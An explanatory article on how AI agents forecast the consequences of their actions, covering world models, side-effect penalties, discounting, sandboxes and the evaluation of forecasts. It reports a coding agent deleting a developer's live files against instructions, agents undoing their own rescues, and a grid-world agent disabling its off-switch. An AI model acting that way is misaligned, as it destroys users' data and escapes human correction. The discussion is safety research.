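# How AI agents foresee the consequences of their actions, and how that foresight can be checked

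## What foresight consists of

Foresight in an artificial agent means predicting how an action would change the world and using that prediction to choose what to do. People do this constantly, for instance when they decide against pulling the bottom box out of a stack. Until recently, most software did not choose its own actions, so the question of foresight hardly arose. Programs built on large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, now choose actions such as running commands, editing files, browsing websites and placing orders. Some of these actions cannot be undone. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Amazon's site, where an agent can submit an order, create an account or change privacy settings within a few clicks.

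### Agents, states and observations

An agent is anything that takes actions and gets information back about their effects, such as a person, a robot or a program. In an LLM agent, the language model writes a command, and a surrounding program runs it and returns the output as text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the "harness".

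The state of the world is a complete description of how things stand at one moment. An agent receives only an observation, which is a partial view of the state, such as a camera frame or a directory listing. World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional scenes, describes a loop in its essay *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) in which actions change the state, the state gives rise to observations, and observations inform the next action. The agent's policy is the rule or model that picks the next action based on what the agent has seen so far.

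Suppose a user asks an agent to free 50 GB on a research group's shared server. The agent lists the largest directories and finds one named "old-runs", which holds 120 GB and whose files haven't changed for fourteen months. That listing is an observation. The state also includes a reporting job, set up by a colleague, that reads three tables from the directory on the first of every month, but the listing doesn't show it.

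In September 2026, a gap of this kind led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to delete a developer's working files, although the developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), ten recovery tasks went well. In the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test copy containing 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the developer's live data. While clearing the copy, it treated the pointers as ordinary folders, followed them, and deleted 48,218 working files along with the roughly 7,300 it was supposed to remove. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) puts the time at just over 100 seconds. Predicting that deletion would clear the test copy is reasonable for ordinary folders, but the agent started from a wrong description of what the folders were.

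### The loop

For the purposes of foresight, a world model is anything that takes a situation and an action and returns a predicted next situation. The term is also used more broadly, and World Labs complains that it is applied both to a video generator with beautiful but physically impossible flames and to a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that work in text, defines the predicted next state as the output of a model applied to the current state and a candidate action, which is one the agent is considering but has not yet carried out. The predicted state may be a web page, a terminal's output or a user's reply.

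Write s for the agent's own description of the situation, which it assembles from its instructions and its observations so far. One pass through the loop then has six steps:

1. Propose: draw up a set A of candidate actions, often by sampling the policy several times.
2. Predict: for each action a in A, compute ŝ₁ = M(s, a). The hat marks a prediction.
3. Score: give each predicted situation a number V(ŝ₁), the value estimate, which says how good that situation is, including what may follow from it.
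4. Choose: take the action for which V(M(s, a)) is largest.
5. Act: carry out that action in the real environment and receive a new observation.
6. Compare: set the new observation against the prediction, correct s, and start again.

Gu and colleagues' web agent, WebDreamer, follows the first five steps almost exactly. A language model proposes clicks, drops the irrelevant ones, and describes in a sentence or two what each remaining click would change. It then rates each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent averages several ratings before it clicks. An agent can learn to predict better in the sixth step. In *WMLLM* (2026), a training method for agents that solve optimisation problems, the policy must predict what its proposed solution will lead to before trying it, and the size of the error affects the training signal.

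An agent can also predict more than one step ahead. It feeds ŝ₁ back into the model with a further action to get ŝ₂ = M(ŝ₁, a₂), and so on. This sequence is called a rollout, and the number of steps it covers is the horizon, H. For deletion on the server, a correct rollout would roughly begin with the disk gaining 120 GB of free space. On the first of the month, the reporting job would start and find no tables, so the report would not come out, and nobody would have a copy of the data. With H = 1, the agent predicts only the freed disk space. With a longer horizon, an early error carries forward into everything after it, because each prediction starts from the one before.

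### Once through, on the server

The agent considers deleting the directory, compressing it file by file, or asking the directory's owner. It does not know whether anyone still uses the files, so its prediction has to include a probability, p, that someone does.

Deletion frees 120 GB immediately, but anyone who later needs the files can't recover them, because the server keeps no backup. Compression frees about 60 GB and preserves the data, but a program that looks for a file under its old name will fail until someone unpacks the file. Asking the owner frees nothing today, but the agent expects the owner to reply tomorrow, either agreeing or suggesting something else that can go.

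Suppose the scoring rule gives 1 for a finished task and subtracts 0.1 for the processor time that compression takes, 0.2 for a day's delay, 3 for a broken job and 20 for the permanent loss of data in use. Weighting each loss by its probability gives these scores:

| Candidate action | Expected score | p = 0.1% | p = 2% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 − 20p | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Compress | 0.9 − 3p | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
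| Ask the owner | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Deletion is the best choice only when p is below about 0.6 percent. Compression is best from there up to about 3.3 percent, and above that the agent should ask. Probably no agent could tell 2 percent from 5 percent using only a directory listing, which is itself a reason to ask. An agent that never considers other users is more worrying, because leaving them out has the same effect as setting p to zero, which gives deletion a perfect score.

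Suppose the agent estimates p at 5 percent and asks the owner, who replies within twenty minutes that the monthly job needs three tables and the rest can be deleted. The agent had predicted a day's wait, so it can learn from that error. It also learns something about deletion, but only because the owner happened to mention the job. In general, the comparison step doesn't test the agent's predictions for actions it rejected, only the prediction for the action it took.

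### Reacting, planning and looking ahead

A reactive agent chooses an action directly from what it has seen, without predicting and scoring the consequences. *Internalizing the Future* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to look ahead, writes a reactive policy as π(a | s), the probability of each action given the situation. It writes a policy with foresight as π(a | s, ẑ), where ẑ summarizes the consequences the agent anticipates.

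Li and colleagues judge that many LLM agents remain largely reactive. A coding agent, for example, may patch a file without working out how the change will affect the running program. Looking ahead has improved success rates in some comparisons. On VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on replica websites, Gu and colleagues measured a success rate of 17.6 percent for a reactive agent and 23.6 percent for WebDreamer, which looks ahead. Both ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On the classified-ads site, WebDreamer took about 184 seconds per task and the reactive agent about 68. A third agent, which explored by actually clicking and reset the site to backtrack, reached 26.2 percent, but that method is possible only on a test site.

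A reactive policy can still act safely. If it has learned, from training or from its instructions, always to ask before deleting, it will make the right choice on the server without predicting anything. A sensible action is therefore weak evidence of foresight. A policy with foresight will behave differently from a reactive one in situations the habit doesn't cover, for example when compressing the directory would do the damage and no rule mentions compression.

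Planning is also distinct from foresight. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) reserves "foresight" for anticipating how the environment will evolve, as opposed to generating steps towards a goal. In its example, a household robot plans to open a window to let smoke out but does not anticipate that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill. The server agent could likewise plan to list the largest directories, delete the oldest, confirm the free space and report back. Each step describes what the agent will do, and only the third mentions a result, the free space. A quick way to tell foresight from planning is to look for a statement about the world that could turn out false, such as "No running job reads this directory, and none will fail this month." Once someone records that statement with the action it belongs to, it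 is a forecast that can later be scored.

### Three forms of foresight

Explicit simulation means running a world model separately from the policy to get a predicted outcome. The model can be a physics engine, a trained network, or an isolated copy of the server where the agent deletes the directory and then starts the reporting job to see what happens. It can also be the same language model that chooses the actions, as in WebDreamer with GPT-4o, as long as the prediction comes from a separate run. An engineer can store the predicted outcome, inspect it, and compare it with what actually happened.

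In imagined foresight, the decision-maker pictures or writes out the consequences itself, without running a separate model. People do this in their heads and make errors that psychologists have studied closely. A language model does it when its written reasoning includes a line such as "someone may still need these files, so deleting them is risky". Writing such a line takes almost no extra computation, but its presence doesn't show whether it influenced the decision.

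Look-ahead can also happen inside a trained network without appearing as text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews the evidence from games. Jenner and colleagues found representations of the best upcoming moves, up to three ply ahead (a ply is one player's move), inside the chess network Leela Chess Zero. Bush and colleagues found the sequence of pushes that solves a puzzle encoded in a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. Language models do something similar over short stretches. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, in which candidate rhyme words were active inside the network before it began the second line of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed the planned word or injected another, the second line changed. An ordinary operator cannot read this hidden look-ahead, because only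 this sort of intervention reveals it.

### Craik's models and Tolman's maps

The idea predates AI agents. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) suggested that people and animals carry in their heads a "small-scale model" of the world and of their own possible actions, and can use it to test alternatives before committing to one. In his account, the process consists of translating outside events into symbols, working from those symbols to others, and translating the result back into events. An engineer can thus find out that a bridge will hold without first sending a train over it. The process does not require a mind, as Craik's favourite illustration shows. Kelvin's tide predictor is a set of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea, but it gives the height of the water because its parts combine oscillations in the same way as the tide does.

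Five years later, Edward Tolman argued from experiments on rats in mazes that they form "cognitive maps". According to van Duijn and colleagues, a rat that has learned a maze can take shortcuts it has never walked, which it could not do if it had only memorised a chain of turns. Textbooks often present Tolman as a forerunner of today's internal models, but Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that reading the 1948 paper through later psychology badly distorts its meaning.

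Craik also warned that a working model is a kind of analogy, and that it is bound to break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates.

### What an evaluator has to establish

Anyone deciding whether to rely on an agent's foresight therefore needs to check three places where it can break down. One is the accuracy of its predictions. High average accuracy can be misleading, because a model can still fail in unusual cases. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn almost perfectly on ordinary routes, but its performance fell sharply when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map implied by its predictions contained many streets that could not exist. An unusual action is like a detour for an agent's world model, so accuracy on everyday actions is the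 wrong measure of how well the agent can foresee the consequences.

An accurate forecast can still have poor coverage, meaning that it leaves out consequences that matter. "Deleting this directory will free 120 GB" is true, so the server agent would get full marks on a test that scored only this forecast, even though the deletion also destroyed the tables. To check coverage, the evaluator has to compare the forecast with a list of what could matter to the people affected, and the agent cannot be the only source of that list.

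Finally, the prediction has to affect the choice, and even a correct prediction may fail to do so. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that in Leela, learned priors can override the network's own look-ahead. Qian and colleagues found a comparable failure in the behavior of nine vision-language models, all since superseded. The models could simulate an action before taking it in grid games, navigation and robot-arm tasks. The simulator was a clone of the environment, so its predictions were accurate, yet most of the models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with it than without it. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) measures the effect of forecasts directly by letting the agent draft an action, showing it the forecast and counting how often the draft changes. That count is not enough by itself, because an agent might revise its draft whenever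 it sees a forecast, whatever the forecast says. In the server example, a better test is to compare what the agent does when the forecast is that the reporting job will fail with what it does when the forecast is that the job will run as usual. If the agent deletes the directory in both cases, the prediction did not affect the decision.

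## Choosing which consequences to predict, and how far ahead

An agent's designer must first decide what the agent's predictions should describe. On a Linux server, the command that deletes a directory normally prints nothing when it succeeds. A world model that predicted this empty output would be right whether the directory held junk or the only copy of a colleague's tables. The table below shows four possible prediction targets for the deletion of "old-runs", for an agent that estimates a 5 percent chance that someone still uses the files.

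| Target | Example prediction | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Next observation | The command prints nothing | Every effect that the output doesn't show |
| State of the thing the agent is building or maintaining | 120 GB more free space; the reporting job finds no tables | Any property that nobody chose to track |
| Value estimate | 0 | Which consequences produced the number |
| Probability of harm | 5 percent | The benefits, and usually how bad the harm would be |

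In much of the work on LLM agents, the prediction target is the next observation or something close to it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, presents language models that predict the next state in seven kinds of environment. Training data for this target is easy to collect because every action an agent takes is followed by an observation.

A value estimate is more compact, and planning may need little else. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, predicts only what its search uses and never reconstructs the board. But an engineer who sees only a value of 0 can't tell whether the action has a small chance of disaster or no effect at all. A probability of harm suits a component that blocks dangerous actions, but as the only target it would favor doing nothing. It also gives a broken job and a permanent loss of data the same score if they are equally likely.

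### Predicting the product

When a coding agent edits a file, it receives a message confirming the edit. *Predict the Product, Not the Observation* (2026) points out that this message is the same whether or not the edit fixes the bug. A world model could predict such messages almost perfectly without having learned anything about the program. Running tests is more informative, but the results of the tests an agent runs locally can differ from those of the official tests used to judge whether it has succeeded.

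The paper, released on December 3, proposes that a coding agent should instead forecast the state of the product, meaning whether the code passes the official tests and how the program behaves once rendered. Its training method, PreVision, inserts verified forecasts into the agent's reasoning at key decision points, so that the agent learns to make its own forecasts and act on them. A companion benchmark, ProWM-Bench, measures prediction and task completion on the same tasks from real code repositories. Compared with training the agent only to act, PreVision raised task success by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-MM and by 7.7 points on a combination of SWE-rebench V2 and ScaleSWE. It also improved the agent's product forecasts.

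It is tempting to conclude that the better forecasts caused the better results. A control experiment by Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, is a reason for caution. They trained a small language model to predict the next observation in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and then repeated the training with observations taken from the wrong moments. In a further run, they replaced the reward for good predictions with a coin flip. These are the results when the game supplied a list of allowed actions:

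| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True next observations | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% |

Most of the gain remained even when training made the predictions worse. Without the list of allowed actions, the model trained on mismatched observations solved more tasks than the one trained on true observations (14.5 against 9.0 percent). Che and colleagues found that the trained models compared more candidate actions and got stuck in loops less often, which probably explains much of the improvement. They studied next-observation targets, so their result doesn't refute PreVision, but it means that a comparison with agent-only training can't show how much of PreVision's gain depends on correct forecasts. Training on product forecasts shuffled between tasks would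 test this more directly.

Product forecasts are also hard to get right. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own finished run and forecast its score on hidden test cases. The prompt mentioned the difference between the hidden cases and the development cases. On average, every model overestimated its score, by between 13 points (Beam 1.0) and 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon).

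Someone also has to choose which properties make up "the state of the product." A program can pass every test but use so much memory that the server kills it. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* therefore has models predict peak memory and running time along with test outcomes. For robots, *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026) has the agent write code that turns its observations into named facts, then predict how those facts should change. For a subgoal, the agent picks one quantity to measure and gives the ranges it expects after success and after the most likely failure.

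The same format would work on the server. If deletion succeeds, free space should rise by 115 to 125 GB. If a running program still has the files open, free space should barely change, because Linux doesn't release the space until the program closes them. The agent can then measure free space to find out whether something went wrong and, if so, what.

### The frame problem

Any list of consequences to predict has to stop somewhere, and it's hard to say where. Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), illustrates the difficulty with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but doesn't work out that pulling the wagon will also bring the bomb out.

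Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls, while it is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The next model, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant. Its bomb goes off while it sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to the list of things to ignore.

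John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term "frame problem" for a narrow question about representation in certain planning systems. Dennett uses it for the broader difficulty of applying one's knowledge quickly enough to foresee what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the philosophers' version as the question of which beliefs a robot should re-examine when it acts.

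R2D1 fails because it has to consider each implication in order to dismiss it. A practical agent has to produce a short list of relevant consequences without first considering all the others. Language models have a large advantage over Dennett's robots here, since their training text includes much about what tends to go wrong when people delete files. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang et al., 2026) builds on this kind of knowledge. Before each action, the agent works out which facts about its surroundings it would have to know to choose well, and the method builds training targets from evidence on those points in many past runs. The paper reports that these targets teach the agent more effectively than next observations do. This should help with questions the agent thinks to ask, but an agent that has forgotten about a server's other users won't ask about their running jobs.

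### Penalizing side effects

Another approach penalizes the agent for any large change in what it could do afterwards, which removes the need to list side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* that damage tends to hinder many goals at once. Spilled paint, for instance, hinders every goal that involves a clean factory floor. So an agent that can still pursue a varied set of goals can often still pursue the one its designers should have given it.

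Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent some auxiliary goals alongside its task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then devoted itself to that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

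R is the ordinary score for the task, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by the total for doing nothing stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals.

Suppose the server agent has never thought about other users, so its task scores are 1 for deleting, 0.9 for compressing and 0.8 for asking. Give it three auxiliary goals, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Nothing | Ask | Compress | Delete |
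|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce the monthly report | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Reproduce an old result | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Store a new 100 GB dataset | 5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Penalty divided by 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Final score with λ = 0.5 | – | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Compression scores highest. Deletion would score highest only with λ below about 0.12, and above 0.625 the agent would ask. An agent that doesn't know about the reporting job could hardly have the monthly report among its goals, so we should check the result without that row. The scaled penalty for deletion is still 15/15 = 1, because losing the files also makes it impossible to reproduce an old result. In this example, AUP protects the colleague's tables even though nobody predicted what the colleague needs them for.

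Turner and colleagues tested AUP in small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. An ordinary learning agent headed straight for its target, pushing a crate into a corner where it could not be retrieved in one world and bumping into a person in another. AUP agents avoided both with as few as five random goals. These results are encouraging, but far more can go wrong on a shared server than in a grid with one crate. λ also has to be chosen carefully, because in these tests an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by adjusting λ while the agent runs, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

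### Compared with what?

The penalty depends on its baseline, the situation against which the agent measures change. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the penalty also covers changes it didn't cause, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. In one grid world, an agent with this baseline stopped a pallet that was moving towards a person. On the server, such an agent might block colleagues from saving new files.

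The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This can lead to a different problem, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose the agent's task is to rescue a directory that a scheduled clean-up is about to remove. The agent rescues the directory, collects its reward, and then deletes the directory because it would have been gone without the agent. In the tests, agents with this baseline saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt and then put it back on the belt.

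At every step, AUP's formula compares acting now only with doing nothing now. Once the agent has rescued the directory, doing nothing would leave it intact, so deleting it incurs a penalty.

This baseline has its own weakness in handling delayed effects. If the server agent schedules the deletion for midnight, its abilities barely change at that moment, because an agent devoted to reproducing old results could cancel the job at the next step. In a similar case from Turner and colleagues, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996 (explained below), disabling the switch now is worth 250 on that goal. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because that value is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch one step later. The penalty for disabling the switch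 is therefore 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250.

Their remedy is to run a model further ahead. The agent compares what happens if it acts once and then does nothing for several steps with what happens if it does nothing throughout. For the scheduled deletion, the rollout has to extend past midnight. With this change, AUP passed all five of their tests, while the version without rollouts failed the off-switch test. However, the agents that planned ahead had perfect models of their grids, which a real agent would not have.

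Another objection is that AUP penalizes improvements. A fifth of the penalty for deletion on the server comes from the extra room for a new dataset, which is close to what the user asked for. Turner and colleagues count gains on purpose, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A penalty on losses alone would leave the agent free to resist correction, and the variant that counted only losses did disable the off-switch.

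The Q-values also describe what the agent itself could achieve, so harm to a colleague affects the penalty only if it changes how well the agent could achieve some auxiliary goal.

### The horizon and the discount factor

An effect beyond the horizon gets no weight at all. If the agent looks ten days ahead and the reporting job fails on day 30, deletion looks harmless. Many agents also use a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. With rₖ for the gain or loss k steps from now, the score is

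r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴr_H

Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no natural end. For example, a gain of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 250 for γ = 0.996. Discounting also gives less weight to distant predictions, which tend to be less reliable.

Suppose each step is one day, and deletion scores 1 today but causes a loss of 20 on day 30. Asking the owner still scores 0.8.

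| γ | Weight of day 30 | Delete, loss certain | Delete, 5 percent chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −19.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.740 | −13.79 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.215 | −3.29 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.042 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, an agent that is certain it will destroy the tables still prefers deleting them to asking. With γ = 0.9, it would ask if the loss were certain, but a 5 percent chance of the same loss barely changes the score. The forecast is correct in both cases, but discounting greatly reduces the weight of the predicted loss.

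The effect of a discount factor γ depends on how much time each step covers. If an agent runs a hundred commands a day and each counts as a step, day 30 is 3,000 steps away. Even with γ = 0.996, a consequence on that day gets a weight of only about six millionths.

Raising γ and H makes an agent rely more on distant predictions, which are less accurate because errors build up over long rollouts. *Debugging Code World Models* (2026) examined models that simulate a program line by line and found that accuracy fell with the number of steps, mainly because the models got the next operation wrong. When the researchers supplied the correct operations, a model tracked the program's state accurately for more than 128 steps. This result is encouraging for checking a fixed script, where the operations are known, but less so for predicting what an agent or a colleague will do next.

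It is often better to predict the distant event directly. "Will any scheduled job fail in the next 31 days?" is a single forecast with no intermediate steps, and an engineer can give a permanent loss its full weight however late it occurs. There is some evidence that language models contain information useful for such forecasts. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of models working on code. The classifiers predicted the outcomes of edits the agent had not yet made, and did so better than chance up to roughly 25 steps ahead. However, anyone considering an irreversible action would want forecasts that are much more accurate than chance.

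### What other people will believe and do

Suppose the agent compresses "old-runs" without leaving a note. A technical model correctly predicts that no data will be lost. But the next week, a colleague can't find a table under its old name, assumes someone deleted it, and spends two days recreating it. A short note in the directory would have prevented this. The note barely changes the state of the disk, so an agent that models only the disk can't foresee the difference the note makes to the colleague.

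Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, propose a state with two parts, s = (s_phy, s_ment). The physical part covers objects and events, and the mental part covers what people believe, want, feel and consider acceptable. An action also has two parts, what the agent physically does and what it means by it. One step of prediction is then

T(s′ | s, a) = T_phy(s′_phy | s_phy, s_ment, a_phy) × T_ment(s′_ment | s_phy, s_ment, a_phy, a_ment)

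The first factor includes people's mental states because their intentions affect what physically happens next. It leaves out the action's meaning because an intention to reassure someone has no physical effect until it becomes speech or a gesture. The second factor includes everything because how a person takes a message depends on the words, the situation and what they already believed.

To test this, Fei and Zhao built 448 short scenes in text, images and video. A model has to choose which of six actions a character will take next. In the simplest example, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away, and a model that tracks only the mug will predict her behavior wrongly. Their system describes the scene, works out what the character knows, simulates the result of each option and scores it. The system averaged 87.9 across eight language models, compared with 75.8 without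 the mental part and 71.4 without the physical part. People scored 98.5.

The drop of 12 points partly reflects removing a component from a system designed around it. The same language models scored 74.6 when they only reasoned in writing before answering, so simulation without mental states was hardly better than no simulation. When Fei and Zhao replaced the output of individual stages with correct answers for one of the models, supplying the correct next states helped most, so predicting how a situation changes seems to be harder than describing it. These results concern characters in prepared scenes with six options to choose from. Real colleagues have more options, and they may react to the fact that an AI agent is acting.

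Modeling people also takes considerable resources. Fei and Zhao say it is worthwhile only when the person lacks some information about the situation, the person's beliefs or wishes affect which action is best, and the action carries a social meaning beyond its physical effects. They measure the benefit as the difference in expected utility between the best action chosen using the person's mental state and the best chosen without it. If the colleague's two wasted days reduce utility by 1 on the server's scale, silent compression falls from 0.9 to −0.1. Knowing what the colleague will believe is then worth about 1 to an agent that would otherwise have left no note, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the compressed files.

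## Getting a predictor: copies, learned models and language models

Before the server agent compresses "old-runs", it would help to know how much space that will free and which programs will stop working. The agent can test the compression in an isolated copy of the server, run a model trained on records of earlier commands and their results, or ask a general language model what would happen. The copy is usually the most accurate, and the language model is the easiest to set up. The three methods also differ in what the agent has to know beforehand. This matters a great deal when the important fact is the existence of a reporting job the agent doesn't know about.

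### Trying the action on a copy

A sandbox is an isolated copy of the real environment in which an agent can try an action without real effects. The result depends on everything in the copy, including things nobody thought to mention. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a common command for removing the files left by an earlier build and then rebuilding the program. In one workspace it deletes only those files, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's history, because a file there defines "clean" differently. A predictor that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

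The Caper system takes a snapshot of the agent's container (a lightweight isolated environment) and runs the command there. It records which files changed and which network connections the command attempted, then keeps the new state or restores the snapshot. When the component that makes this decision received predicted effects, it let less harm through but still blocked harmless commands. When it received observed effects, it made fewer errors of both kinds.

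Saving and restoring snapshots now takes little time. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured about 1.07 seconds to save a snapshot and 0.42 seconds to restore one with E2B, an existing sandbox system. Copying the files and replaying every earlier action took 14.2 seconds per restore. A typical step in their coding tasks changed only about 0.005 percent of the files and 12 percent of the memory in use, so DeltaBox stores only the changes and takes about 11 milliseconds to save a snapshot and 2 to restore one. *Planarian* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, reports that a snapshot after every tool call added 1 percent to the running time of system-administration tasks, compared with 20 percent for full snapshots. The action itself still takes as long in the sandbox as it would in reality.

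A snapshot has to include running programs as well as files. If the agent restores only the files, a program that is still running may hold file contents in memory that no longer match the disk.

The copy also predicts only as far ahead as someone runs it. The agent will see the reporting job fail only if it starts the job or moves the copy's clock to the first of the month. *SetupX* (2026), a system for installing software projects, deals with a similar delay. A fix can appear to work and then cause a conflict several steps later, so the agent keeps a stack of snapshots and can return to any of them.

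A copy of the server doesn't include the reporting job if that job runs on a different machine. A copy can also cause problems if it stays connected to the original. Claude Code's deletion of a developer's working files began in such a copy. Caper switches off outgoing network access because restoring a snapshot can't undo effects outside the container.

A dry run takes fewer resources than a sandbox. The tool works out what it would do and stops before doing it. Terraform, a program that sets up cloud servers from configuration files, offers dry runs. Its maker, HashiCorp, warns that the final effect can differ from the preview if other people make changes in the meantime, and advises checking the plan again before applying it. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes an error that can occur even when nobody else changes anything. Sometimes Terraform can't read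 a value until it has made a change, so it marks everything that depends on the value as possibly changing, and the preview lists updates that never happen. This error is at least cautious, because it overstates what will change. A dry run of the deletion on the server would understate the consequences, since it would correctly list every file to be removed but omit the effect on the reporting job.

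### Asking a language model

A language model can use what it learned from general training text to make predictions about an environment, without a copy of that environment or records from it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls this implicit world knowledge and distinguishes it from explicit training on records of interaction.

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that language models' implicit knowledge was a poor guide to what an action would do on a website. It tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Each model saw a page and the correct next action, then had to pick the real next page over a similar-looking one from the same session. The models averaged 54.75 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing and far below people.

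A second test measured how much better predictions would have helped. GPT-4o picked the right action from ten candidates 53 percent of the time, and 73 percent of the time when it also saw the page each action would lead to. Labs have long since replaced all four models, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The remedy that Chae and colleagues proposed has held up better. Web pages in their data averaged about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and a click usually changes only a small part of a page. A model trained to predict the whole next page therefore learns mostly to copy. The researchers matched the elements of each page with those of the next and listed what the action had updated, deleted or added. A language model turned each list into a short description, and they trained a world model to predict only that description. Predicting the description takes less computation,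 and the prediction is easier to check, provided that the description mentions the change that matters.

Engineers can correct for some predictable errors by changing how they word the prompt. The prompt in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (2026) tells the model to write "effect uncertain" instead of assuming success, and to predict that an action which has already failed will fail again unless something relevant has changed. However, the predictions added little for agents that already had tutorials, probably because a tutorial usually describes what each step leads to.

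### Training on recorded transitions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, compared two ways of getting models to predict the next state in five text environments. They showed seven large models three examples and asked them for predictions, and they trained much smaller models on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The table gives the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the real result.

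| Environment | Best large model, three examples | Trained 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0.0 | 48.9 |

Exact matching counts a correct prediction as wrong if the wording differs, but the scores near 99 percent come from favorable conditions. ALFWorld and SciWorld follow fixed rules. The models also received a full description of the starting state, which nobody has for a shared server and which can include things an agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer.

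To test longer predictions, the researchers let agents complete whole tasks inside the trained model and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' ordinary success rate, so a ratio near 1 means that plans made in the model also work in reality. The average was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where the model had to predict the shop's search results. When the simulation began from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Similarly, an agent can often read whatever it can safely read and predict only the rest.

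The choice of training records also matters, because records of one strong agent include few of the odd things that other agents do. In SciWorld, plans by the weaker GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of 0.49 when the model was trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs, and 0.81 when it was trained on the same number of runs from four different agents. Records of competent work also contain few accidents, which makes accidents harder to predict.

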